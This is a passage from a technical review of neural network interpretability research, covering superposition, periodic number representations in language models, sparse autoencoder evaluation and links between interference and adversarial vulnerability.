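Training on squared error still produced a network that computed only half of the 100 features. Training on the fourth power of the error produced one that computed all 100 about equally well. The standard deviation of the errors across features, divided by their mean, was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with every exponent tested from 2.5 to 8.

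The network trained on the fourth power uses a shared binary code. Each feature strongly activates five to seven units, which form its codeword. The weights fall into two clear groups, averaging 0.34 for units in the codeword and −0.02 for the others. Each unit belongs to the codewords of 10 to 12 features, so one active unit leaves about 11 candidates. There are 1,225 possible pairs of units, and the 100 codewords contain roughly that many pairs in total. In an evenly spread code, each pair would therefore appear in about one codeword, and two active units would almost identify a single active feature.

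To test whether the codewords identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced onto the units of another feature's codeword. The decoder's largest output switched to the second feature for every pair with codewords of equal length. They also replaced the decoder with a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, the standard linear approximation to its inverse, and the loss rose by only 15%.

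They then rebuilt the network from much simpler descriptions. The versions with three numbers use one weight for the units in a codeword, one weight for all other units and one scale for the decoder.

| Network | Fourth-power loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 1.00 |
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords of five units with small overlaps, three numbers | 1.12 |
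| Random codewords of five units, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the features computed, constant added to the rest | 26 |
| Half the features computed, rest ignored | 28 |

These tests are convincing evidence that the network computes with shared units. None of the designed codes did better than the network's own code, but that doesn't prove the network's code is optimal. The choice of codewords seems to matter little as long as their overlaps are small.

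### Why the exponent matters

A short calculation explains much of the difference between the two losses. If one feature is active with a positive value, the output is proportional to that value, because the units have no biases. Setting each feature to 1 in turn, with the others at 0, gives outputs that form a 100 × 100 matrix, which should be the identity. With 50 units, the matrix has a rank of at most 50, and any such matrix differs from the identity by a total squared error of at least 50. Computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest gives exactly 50, so a shared code can't achieve a lower squared error on these inputs. Inputs with several active features could in principle change this, but in the experiment the trained network still computed only half the features.

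Now suppose a shared code reproduces every feature with the same slope g. Each active feature also disturbs the other 99 outputs. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a version of the Welch bound for any linear readout, which implies that the squares of these disturbances add up to at least g² on average. The squared error per feature is then at least (1 − g)² + g², which is never below ½. With fourth powers, 99 small errors of about 0.1g each cost very little, and the loss can fall to about

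(1 − g)⁴ + g⁴/99

This has a minimum of about 0.006 at g = 0.82, compared with an average of 0.5 when the network ignores half the features. The trained network has a mean slope of about 0.81, according to Shi and colleagues. Its real advantage is smaller than this estimate, probably because the interference isn't perfectly even and several features are often active together.

The toy autoencoders of Elhage and colleagues learned to share dimensions between features under ordinary squared error, probably because their final ReLU removes negative interference. The compressed-computation network has a linear output, so all its interference remains. As before, whether sharing units is worthwhile depends on how they are read out.

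Borobia and colleagues found that the loss had a similar effect in 400 small trained networks. After training on squared error, the smallest average interference that a linear readout could achieve was 19 to 32 times the lower limit for any code of the same size. It was almost exactly at that limit after training on the fourth power of the error. With squared error, no linear rule could reliably read every feature, even when only one was active. With the fourth power, the number of active features needed to make some feature unreadable in the worst case rose with width, from about 4.5 to 10.5 at 400 units.

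Random codes also reach the limit, so reaching it does not alone show that training found an efficient code. In the worst case, the networks trained on the fourth power tolerated more active features than untrained codes, but this advantage fell from 42% to 18% as the layers grew wider.

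## Do trained networks use codes that are ambiguous unit by unit?

Some trained networks use codes whose units are ambiguous individually. Language models store numbers partly as remainders, and many numbers share the same remainder. At least one model estimates the space left on a line of text using components that individually can't distinguish some distances. Interventions show that the models use these codes. The evidence that the codes save capacity is much weaker, because decimal notation and arithmetic training can also produce them.

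### A number as a set of remainders

Remainders are a simple way to split one quantity into ambiguous parts. The remainder when 37 is divided by 10, written 37 modulo 10, is 7. Nine other whole numbers below 100 have the same remainder. The table shows four such parts of 37.

| Part | Value for 37 | Numbers from 0 to 99 with this value | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| modulo 2 | 1 | 50 | 1 bit |
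| modulo 5 | 2 | 20 | 2.32 bits |
| modulo 10 | 7 | 10 | 3.32 bits |
| modulo 100 | 37 | 1 | 6.64 bits |

If the values were exact, the last remainder, modulo 100, would be enough to identify the number. But suppose a network stores each remainder as an angle on a circle, and noise can shift an angle by up to 15 degrees. The points on the modulo 100 circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a reading of 37 could come from any number from 33 to 41. The points on the modulo 10 circle are 36 degrees apart, so the same noise can't turn one last digit into another. If that circle gives a last digit of 7, the number must be 37, because no other number from 33 to 41 ends in 7. The modulo 10 circle resolves the ambiguity of the modulo 100 circle, as an invertible channel does for a folded one.

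The remainders modulo 2 and 5 together give the same information as the last digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Storing the remainders modulo 2, 5, 10 and 100 exactly and separately takes 13.29 bits, twice the 6.64 bits needed to distinguish 100 numbers. Moduli that share no factors are much more efficient. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders modulo 3, 5 and 7 distinguish 105 numbers, and storing them takes only 6.71 bits in total. Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 are a poor choice for saving bits, although the repetition could help to correct errors.

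### Adding on a clock face

The first trained examples came from networks that learned only modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) traces the history. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that small transformers learn to place the numbers on circles. Nanda and colleagues then explained how such a network can add two numbers by adding their angles, a method now called the Clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found another method, the Pizza algorithm, in some networks.

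*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) compares networks trained on modular addition to an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each periodic component leaves several answers possible, and combining the components singles out one. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, cite a proof that periodic representations are optimal in certain settings of this kind. But modular addition is periodic, so periodic representations would suit the task even if the networks had unlimited capacity.

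### The number helix in language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for circles in the general language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. In GPT-J, the activations for the numbers from 0 to 360 varied strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. For numbers below 100, the activations also had a component that rose steadily with the number. They therefore described a number's activation as a straight line plus four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and called this shape a helix. They included 100 partly because our number system is decimal.

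The study tested whether the models use the helix by replacing a model's activation for the first number in an addition problem with one from another problem. If the replacement contains what the model uses to add, the score for the other problem's answer should rise. In GPT-J, replacing the whole activation raised this score by 8.34 at the best layer. A replacement containing only the helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine principal components (the directions of greatest variance) and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. Removing the helix harmed addition about as much as removing the entire activation. The helix did worse than the principal components on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so the models' number code probably includes more than the helix.

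The helix's components are mostly at right angles to each other, so it isn't an example of superposition. It also doesn't save width, since it spreads one number over as many as nine dimensions. Its circles lie in the main data stream, where single coordinates have no special meaning, so they aren't units.

However, the neurons that read the helix are units, and many have folded responses. In GPT-J, the inputs of the most influential neurons oscillate as the sum of the two numbers increases, most often with periods of 2, 5, 10 or 100. A neuron with a period of 10 has about 40 branches over the possible sums from 0 to 198. Its output separates neighbouring sums well but doesn't distinguish 14 from 24, so the neuron is ambiguous, not just weak. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fixed all but about 1% of the neurons at their average values, the model could still answer 80% of the prompts, so it does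 rely on this group.

GPT-J's mistakes look like those of a folded code. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. These are gross errors, because the last digit is right but the tens digit is wrong. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced them to the final readout, whose scores for the candidate answers also rise and fall with a period of 10. They had first suspected failures to carry, but an error of −10 was no more likely when the last digits added up to more than 10.

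### Is the helix an efficient code?

Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that the circles protect addition from noise. They fitted a straight line to GPT-J's number representations and added numbers along it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. The line fits with an R² of 0.997, but over the numbers from 0 to 99 that leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is too much for exact addition. This supports the idea that the circles provide precision that the line lacks. However, the comparison covers only one alternative and doesn't show how close the helix is to the best possible code.

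*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) derives an optimal code, but only for a single coordinate with a limited range and fixed noise. This code gives each number space in proportion to how often it occurs. If the frequency of a number n falls as 1/n, the code is logarithmic, so the numbers from 1 to 10 take up as much of the range as those from 10 to 100. The optimal response never changes direction as n increases, which agrees with the earlier conclusion that folding doesn't help a single channel. The derivation doesn't show whether the helix is optimal, because the helix represents each number with several coordinates together.

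The periods probably come from decimal text. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, in older word embeddings, and in the raw frequencies of numbers in a training corpus. The pattern in the frequencies doesn't depend on a network and presumably reflects a preference for round numbers.

A periodic pattern in the activations doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read the remainders. Fu and colleagues trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect classification. For the remainder modulo 10, the probe scored 85 on a transformer but no better than chance on an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network. The LSTM had the stronger pattern at period 10, but its embeddings also varied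 so much among numbers with the same last digit that the probe couldn't recover the digit.

They also retrained the transformer after replacing the numbers in its training text with random ones drawn at the original frequencies. The periodic pattern remained, but the probes' accuracy fell to chance. So number frequencies alone can produce the pattern, but probes can decode remainders only when the model is trained on numbers in meaningful contexts.

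In models trained from scratch on addition, how numbers were split into tokens also mattered. If a sum spans several tokens, the model has to compute each token modulo 1,000, and it learns circles. If each number is a single token, whether the model learns circles depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

These results show that limited capacity isn't needed to explain the periods, but they don't rule out that it contributes. In existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. If limited capacity were the main cause, we might expect the code to fade in the largest models, although larger models also have more features to store.

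The training method can also matter. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two models trained to multiply. One places the ten digits at the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. The pentagon gives the remainder modulo 2 and the corner gives the remainder modulo 5, so each is ambiguous alone but together they identify the digit. The other model, trained with ordinary fine-tuning, has no obvious such pattern.

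### Months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, provide the clearest evidence that the periods a language model uses need not suit the task. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same decimal code as for ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle and could in principle move around that circle.

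They showed this by transplanting part of the activation at layer 18 from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In over 60% of cases, the model then answered with the sum, such as 14, or with a number exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. The transplant from "six months after August" raised the probability of 114 as well as 14, possibly because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. The transplanted part was consistent with both numbers, and nothing else in the activation reliably distinguished between them.

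Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer's feed-forward block, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They form clusters, each for one period. Feucht and colleagues also trained probes for the periodic components on ordinary addition and used them to alter the answers to calendar questions. For example, changing the hidden sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The method worked across all the tasks, but they had to make the components ten times their normal size, so other parts of the activation may also carry the sum.

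A code designed for months would use a period of 12, or periods of 3 and 4. Llama uses periods of 2, 5 and 10 because it reuses a general mechanism. Reusing the mechanism might save weights, but the resulting code isn't the most efficient one for months.

*Convergent Evolution* and *Arithmetic in the Wild* also weaken an analogy between the number codes of language models and grid cells. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) lists these number codes alongside the periodic responses of grid cells. According to *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), cells with several firing locations are optimal when neurons are scarce and the loss is nonlinear, while cells with a single location are best when neurons are plentiful. A similar shortage could favour periodic number codes, but it wouldn't explain why the periods are decimal.

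### Counting characters

Gurnee and colleagues studied a quantity that is not written in digits in the input. When a text has lines of fixed width, a language model has to predict where each line ends. It receives tokens, not characters, so it must work out how many characters the current line contains. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this well for widths from 15 to 150 characters.

The model represents the count along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations after the second layer for each count from 1 to 150, and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages. In these dimensions, the counts follow a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. The twists fit a longer curve into the same space, which keeps neighbouring counts further apart, as in Shannon's zigzag. A straight line would need either very long activation vectors or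 very small gaps between counts.

Ten features from a sparse dictionary cover the curve, each active over its own range of counts. A feature active from about 35 to 55 characters has the same value at two counts, one on each side of its peak. The next feature, active from about 45 to 65, can be used to distinguish these two counts. Each feature has a folded response with two branches, though it is a direction in the layer and not a unit.

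Two interventions show that the model uses these dimensions. Setting them to zero made predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. Replacing its count with the average activation for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

The closest match to folded channels comes in the next step, when the model estimates how many characters remain. It does this with attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Its output lies almost along a single line and changes most between 0 and 10 characters and again between 15 and 20. Two other heads change most from 10 to 20 and from 5 to 15. The sum of the three outputs follows a curve in two dimensions on which all the remaining character counts are well separated. As before, removing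 these two dimensions mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, so the model uses the combined estimate.

This arrangement has the main elements of Bauer and Bialek's model: one signal, several limited channels, and ambiguity that disappears when a later stage combines them. But the limit is different, because it concerns what a head can compute. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the network needs several heads because one head can only mix its inputs linearly, and so can't bend the curve enough. They didn't measure how many bits each head carries.

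The researchers call the curve's ripples optimal only in toy models. In one, each of 150 points on a circle should be similar to its neighbours and unrelated to the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions, but the best approximation in five dimensions has ripples. Ripples also appear in a simulation where 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere attract their neighbours and repel all the others. One would therefore expect ripples when a network squeezes a long curve into a few dimensions. The toy models don't measure how close Haiku's curve is to an optimum, and their optimum depends on the similarity pattern the researchers chose.

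*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a language model's representation of character counts with an idealised helix, one circle plus a straight line. For counts from 20 to 300, the helix captured only 18% of the variance at the fifth layer. The comparison does not test whether the code is optimal, but it suggests that the curve is less regular over long ranges than it looks in pictures.

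### How many units must one read together?

Researchers find periodic codes and curves when they already have a quantity in mind. A more general approach is to measure how much of a layer's information is available only from several units at once. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) defined representational complexity for this purpose in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*. They use partial information decomposition to split the information about a target into parts, then find the smallest number of units that can supply each part. Representational complexity is the average of these numbers, weighted by the size of each part in bits.

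The complexity is 1 if every part of the information can be read from a single unit. This is true of sixteen neurons that are each on for a different item. The four-neuron binary code for the same sixteen items has a complexity of 1.67, and an XOR of two units with eight levels each has a complexity of 1.89, close to its maximum of 2. These values depend on the measure of redundancy. Under Harder and colleagues' identity property, for instance, a two-digit binary code would have a complexity of 1.

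Ehrlich and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It had three successive layers with only five units each, and each unit could take eight values. Complexity fell during training and from one layer to the next. It also fell in the last layers of a network that classified photographs, where it ended close to 1. The networks thus moved towards codes in which single units carry most of the information about the answer.

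This is evidence against ambiguous codes only when a layer has capacity to spare. Five units with eight values each can carry 15 bits, while identifying one of ten digits takes 3.32 bits. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that a code has to put more of its information into combinations of units as it approaches the layer's capacity. These layers were far from that point. Using one output unit per class may also have favoured simple codes. However, when the output was a binary code with a complexity of 1.46, the hidden layers' complexity still fell below that value.

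The number of parts grows so fast with the number of units that the full calculation is feasible only for up to five units. For a layer of ten units, Ehrlich and colleagues treated pairs of units as single units, which determines the complexity only to within a factor of two. A measure by Reing and colleagues that needs less computation stayed higher in the same network and didn't fall from layer to layer, so part of the result depends on how one defines joint information.

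### Synergy between attention heads

In large language models, researchers have measured synergy only between pairs of components. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek V2 Lite and models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families. They recorded the length of each attention head's output vector at every token of a 100-token response. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much synergy and redundancy persisted from one token to the next. For DeepSeek, they replaced heads with experts, which are subnetworks that are only active on some tokens.

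Attention heads in the middle layers ranked highest for synergy relative to redundancy, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Switching off heads in order from most to least synergistic changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads.

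They also fine-tuned half the heads of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training the more synergistic half with reinforcement learning gave better results than training the redundant half or a random half. The choice of half made no significant difference with supervised training.

These experiments show that the middle heads are important, but it is less clear that they hold information available only jointly. The length of a vector ignores its direction, where a head would store most features. The target is also the pair's own future activity, not a property of the input. Like Heiney and colleagues' analysis of neurons, this one covers only pairs, so it would miss a code that needs three heads.

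The measure can also show synergy between unrelated heads. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes its redundancy as minimum mutual information, which, like Barrett's measure, is the smaller of the amounts of information that two sources carry. If each of two heads carries 1 bit about its own next value and nothing about the other's, a direct calculation with this definition gives 2 bits of persistent synergy and no persistent redundancy. A head could therefore rank high because its activity is unlike that of other heads, even if the network never combines them.

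## Is superposition in trained networks a sign of optimal coding?

Sharing dimensions lowers the loss in small trained networks, and the output layers of large language models hold more directions than they have dimensions. Both findings fit the idea that superposition is a good use of limited width, but neither shows that a trained network has found the best arrangement. Features can share units by accident, and random directions already come close to the smallest possible overlap. The standard tool for estimating a network's features can also produce mixtures that aren't in the network.

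### How loss falls with width

The main quantitative support for reading superposition as optimal coding comes from how a model's loss changes with its width. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the tied ReLU autoencoder on features of unequal frequency and controlled how many of them it represented. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the feature vectors, so only the most frequent features stay represented. To produce strong superposition, they used a term that pulls every vector towards length 1, which keeps all the features represented.

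When superposition is weak, most of the loss comes from features that the model doesn't represent. The loss then follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If the i-th most frequent feature has probability proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α − 1) in the ideal case, where m is the model's width. With α = 1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by only 13%. When superposition is strong, the loss falls roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions, so doubling the width halves it. At the same width, models with stronger superposition also had lower loss.

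The 1/m comes from interference. The squared error scales with the squared overlap between feature directions, which averages about 1/m when there are many more features than dimensions. When α is above about 1.5, rare features with larger overlaps dominate the loss, which then falls roughly as 1/m^(2(α − 1)).

Liu and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the output head, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token. More than 50,000 tokens have to share at most a few thousand dimensions, and the mean squared overlap between their directions fell roughly as 1/m. They fitted the loss as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^a and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted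 value of 1.

The exponent is weaker evidence for the mechanism than this agreement suggests. The overlaps come only from the output head, while the loss depends on every layer, and wider models are usually deeper too. Liu and colleagues argue that the losses due to limited width and limited depth should fall at similar rates, but they don't measure them separately. They also derive an exponent of 0.88 for the Chinchilla models by multiplying the rate at which loss falls with the number of parameters (0.35) by the rate at which the number of parameters grows with width (2.52). Any theory that explains the 0.35 would give the same result, with or without superposition.

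Even if superposition causes the 1/m scaling, the code need not be optimal. Random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, which for 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions is only about 9% above the Welch bound, so we can't use the exponent to tell an optimised head from a random one. The toy models provide better evidence, because the directions of their most strongly represented features were much closer to the ideal arrangement than at random initialisation.

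A loss that falls as 1/m, halving each time the layer's width doubles, is also slow compared with what a better decoder could achieve. With sparse optimisation and no noise, the error drops to zero once the layer is wide enough for the number of active features. The 1/m rate is typical of a decoder that treats interference as noise. A code with this loss could be the best available to a network that reads its features in one step, but other decoders could make better use of the layer.

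### How sparse autoencoders estimate features

Tokens are a convenient choice of features because the list is known. For the intermediate layers, researchers have to estimate the features, usually with a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder computes a long list of values from the activation h:

z = ReLU(Ah + b)

Each entry of z is called a latent, and there are usually many more latents than units. The decoder rebuilds the activation as a sum of learned directions, each multiplied by its latent, plus a constant. If the directions have length 1, a common training objective is

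(squared reconstruction error) + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The penalty λ keeps most latents at zero on any one input. Researchers treat the learned directions as estimates of the feature directions and the latents as estimates of the feature values.

The penalty also distorts the estimates. If a single latent represents a value x, the objective is smallest at z = x − λ/2, so the latent is always a little too small, and it is zero when x is below λ/2. Suppose two features with directions at right angles are both active with value 1. Two separate latents have a total activity of 2, while one latent pointing halfway between the two directions needs only 1.41. If the features often occur together, the autoencoder can lower its penalty by adding a combined latent, even though the network stores the features separately.

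*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues more generally that autoencoders mix or split features because they have to keep both the reconstruction error and the code's rate low. The features don't have to be correlated, as long as they are often active on the same input. It also argues that both effects can occur in small and large dictionaries. A latent that responds to two features is therefore weak evidence that the network itself mixes them.

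The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of latents is not a count of the model's features. In their 2024 work on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes, all of which explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The share of latents that never became active in a large sample was about 2% with 1 million latents, 35% with 4 million, and 65% in the largest dictionary.

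### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to get a more meaningful count by giving less weight to latents that are rarely or weakly active. They add up each latent's activity over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives the latent's share pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

F = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

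Four latents with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The proposed measure of superposition is F divided by the number of units, N. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so a layer is in superposition if F/N is above 1.

They tested the measure on 100 toy models that each compressed 20 features into 5 units. They took reference values from the models' weights, then estimated F from the activations with a sparse autoencoder. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. This shows that the autoencoder largely preserves the differences between models, but not that F is the right quantity to estimate.

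Other results also fit the theory of limited width. In small transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences, F settled at about 12 and 10, respectively. When Bereska and colleagues compressed the models to fewer dimensions than these values, performance collapsed and F/N didn't rise above 1. They suggest that the features in these tasks are not sparse enough to share dimensions. In another task, dropout reduced F by up to half, most sharply in narrow networks, possibly because the networks kept several copies of each feature and had less room for others.

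The absolute numbers are less reliable. For one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, the paper gives F as 5,600 in the text and 10,000 in a figure, which would be about 11 or 20 effective features per unit. In a small network trained on a parity task, F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty was at least 0.1, but kept growing when the penalty was 0.01. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks analysed with the same settings, not as a literal count.

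### Why this entropy isn't transmitted information

F depends only on each latent's share of the total activity, but the information in a layer also depends on which features are active together and how much their values vary across inputs. The table shows three cases with 1,000 on/off features that all have equal shares.

| Features active on each input | F | Information in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
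| All 1,000, every time | 1,000 | 0 bits |
| Exactly one, each equally likely | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Exactly ten, every set equally likely | 1,000 | 78 bits |

H is instead the uncertainty about which latent a small amount of activity came from, if that activity were picked at random from the whole sample. H is the same in all three cases, including the first, where the features carry no information.

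F also differs from the number of neurons needed to avoid interference. If the four features in the example with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% vary independently, giving each its own orthogonal direction takes four dimensions, while F is 2.6. Bereska and colleagues base their interpretation on Shannon's source coding theorem, which gives the average number of bits needed to name an item, not the number of neurons needed to store it.

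F/N can also exceed 1 without any superposition. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 100 orthogonal directions, and the autoencoder splits each feature into two latents that are active on different inputs. If all the shares are equal, F is 200 and F/N is 2. Comparisons between networks can also mislead. A fixed penalty shrinks small values by a larger fraction than large ones, so rescaling a layer's activations can change F even if the features stay the same.

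### Partly random autoencoders

An autoencoder can score well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested this on artificial activations with known features. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and trained four types of autoencoder with the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

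When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One found only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9% of the directions, so recovering them was possible. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the fourth design recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, almost all of them the most common features.

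One study compared trained autoencoders with partly random versions on real activations, mostly from the language model Gemma-2-2B. One version kept random decoder directions and another kept a random encoder. A third let the decoder directions change, as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8.

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
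| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions of latents predict their activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing specific model outputs | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point. That is far above the 0.02 or so typical of two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, so the third version has plenty of room to learn. But the versions with fixed random parts also remained competitive. The usual scores therefore can't confirm that an autoencoder has found a language model's sparse features, although the model may still have them. Nor can those scores confirm a claim of optimal coding based on the autoencoder's dictionary.

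### Polysemantic units with width to spare

Units can also become polysemantic when a model has at least as many units as features, as Lecomte and colleagues found in work described by Shi and colleagues. At random initialisation, several features can happen to be closest to the same unit. Noise, or regularisation that favours sparse activity, can then keep them there even though other units are free. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models.

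Features can share a unit by chance even when there are plenty of spare units. Suppose training assigns each of 100 features to one of 1,000 units at random. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a unit, so we should expect about five pairs to share one, although at least 900 units are unused. The shared units would look like the result of compression, but the model would gain nothing from the sharing.

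Units can also be polysemantic without superposition if the features are orthogonal but rotated relative to the units. Some apparent polysemanticity may also come from the inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron for several concepts may share a word form. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money could just be detecting the word.

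Labeling a neuron by the inputs that activate it most strongly is not very reliable either. Shi and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found coherent patterns about as often for random directions as for trained neurons. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from limited width and how much from these other causes.

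### Near-minimal overlap is common

If a network arranged its features to minimise interference, we would expect their overlaps to be close to the theoretical minimum. Borobia and colleagues show why this is a poor test. They compare a code's interference under the best linear readout with the lower limit described earlier. With d features in m dimensions, the ratio of the two is

R = m / (d(d − m)) × (Σᵢ 1/hᵢ − d)

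where hᵢ is called the leverage of feature i. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, hᵢ is the highest R² that a linear decoder can achieve for that feature. The leverages always add up to m, and the ratio is exactly 1 if they are all equal.

Equal leverage doesn't guarantee a good code. Suppose four features share two dimensions, with features 1 and 2 both at (1, 0) and features 3 and 4 both at (0, 1). Each has a leverage of 1/2, so the sum of 1/hᵢ is 8 and the ratio is 2/(4 × 2) × (8 − 4) = 1. This code is at the limit, but no decoder can tell feature 1 from feature 2 without other knowledge. If three features instead share the first direction and only one uses the second, the ratio rises to 1.5.

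Large random codes have nearly equal leverages without any training. In seven random codes with the same shapes as real dictionaries, the ratio was between 1.0000 and 1.0005. Borobia and colleagues then examined 40 published matrices (24 autoencoder dictionaries and 16 language model weight matrices, according to their abstract). All 40 had higher ratios than their random counterparts, from 1.0055 to 1.2018. In the worst case, all 40 also failed with 4 to 40 fewer active features than their random counterparts, where failure means that at least one feature can't be read by any linear rule with a threshold.

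Autoencoders trained with the same method on a randomly initialised copy of a model had ratios between 1.0038 and 1.0065 in all ten layers where the comparison was possible. So the excess in these layers seems to come from something the model learned rather than from training an autoencoder.

A high ratio does not show that the trained codes are worse than random ones, because the lower limit gives every feature the same weight. A network should give common or important features a larger share of its dimensions, which makes the leverages unequal and raises the ratio. A high ratio could therefore come from good allocation, poor allocation or errors in the autoencoder. Telling these apart would require calculating the best code for the features' actual frequencies and importance.

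### Adversarial vulnerability as a possible cost

An adversarial example is an input with a small change chosen to make a network give a wrong answer. Superposition could make such attacks easier. If features have orthogonal directions, changing the feature values by a vector of length η changes any one linear reading by at most η. In an evenly spread code with d features in m dimensions, the largest possible change is η√(d/m), so with ten features per dimension, an attack can change a reading about 3.2 times as much. The attack activates many features slightly so that their interference adds up, which rarely happens with the sparse inputs that the code is suited to.

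A ReLU with a negative bias blocks some of this interference, but not all. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed. Stevinson and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Shi and colleagues review, studied small classifiers that compress their input into m dimensions and then compute a score for each class. In such a model, one can calculate the best attack directly from the weights. To raise the score of class a relative to class b, it changes the input along

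Eᵀ(wₐ − w_b)

where E is the matrix that compresses the input, and wₐ and w_b are the directions from which the model reads the two scores. Attacks found by following the gradient were close to this direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92–0.97.

They also varied how strongly correlations in the inputs constrained the arrangement of directions. As the arrangements in independently trained models became more similar, the share of attacks that transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. When the models had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became orthogonal and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. This is good evidence that interference can cause vulnerability, at least in these models. But the models with orthogonal directions were also wider, so the result doesn't show what an orthogonal code would do at the original width. In vision transformers, attacks were only correlated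 with interference at the output, and the correlation was stronger when the models had fewer dimensions.

In larger networks, the evidence depends on how one measures superposition. If superposition is the main reason networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, training on such examples should reduce superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025) found this reduction in toy models. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, they found that sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust models more accurately at the same sparsity. This could mean that more robust models have less superposition, but their activations might be easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

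Bereska and colleagues found that adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value on tasks with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Among networks with a single hidden layer, those with 8 units lost effective features, while those with 512 units gained them even on ten classes. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half their effective features, while late layers had up to four times as many.

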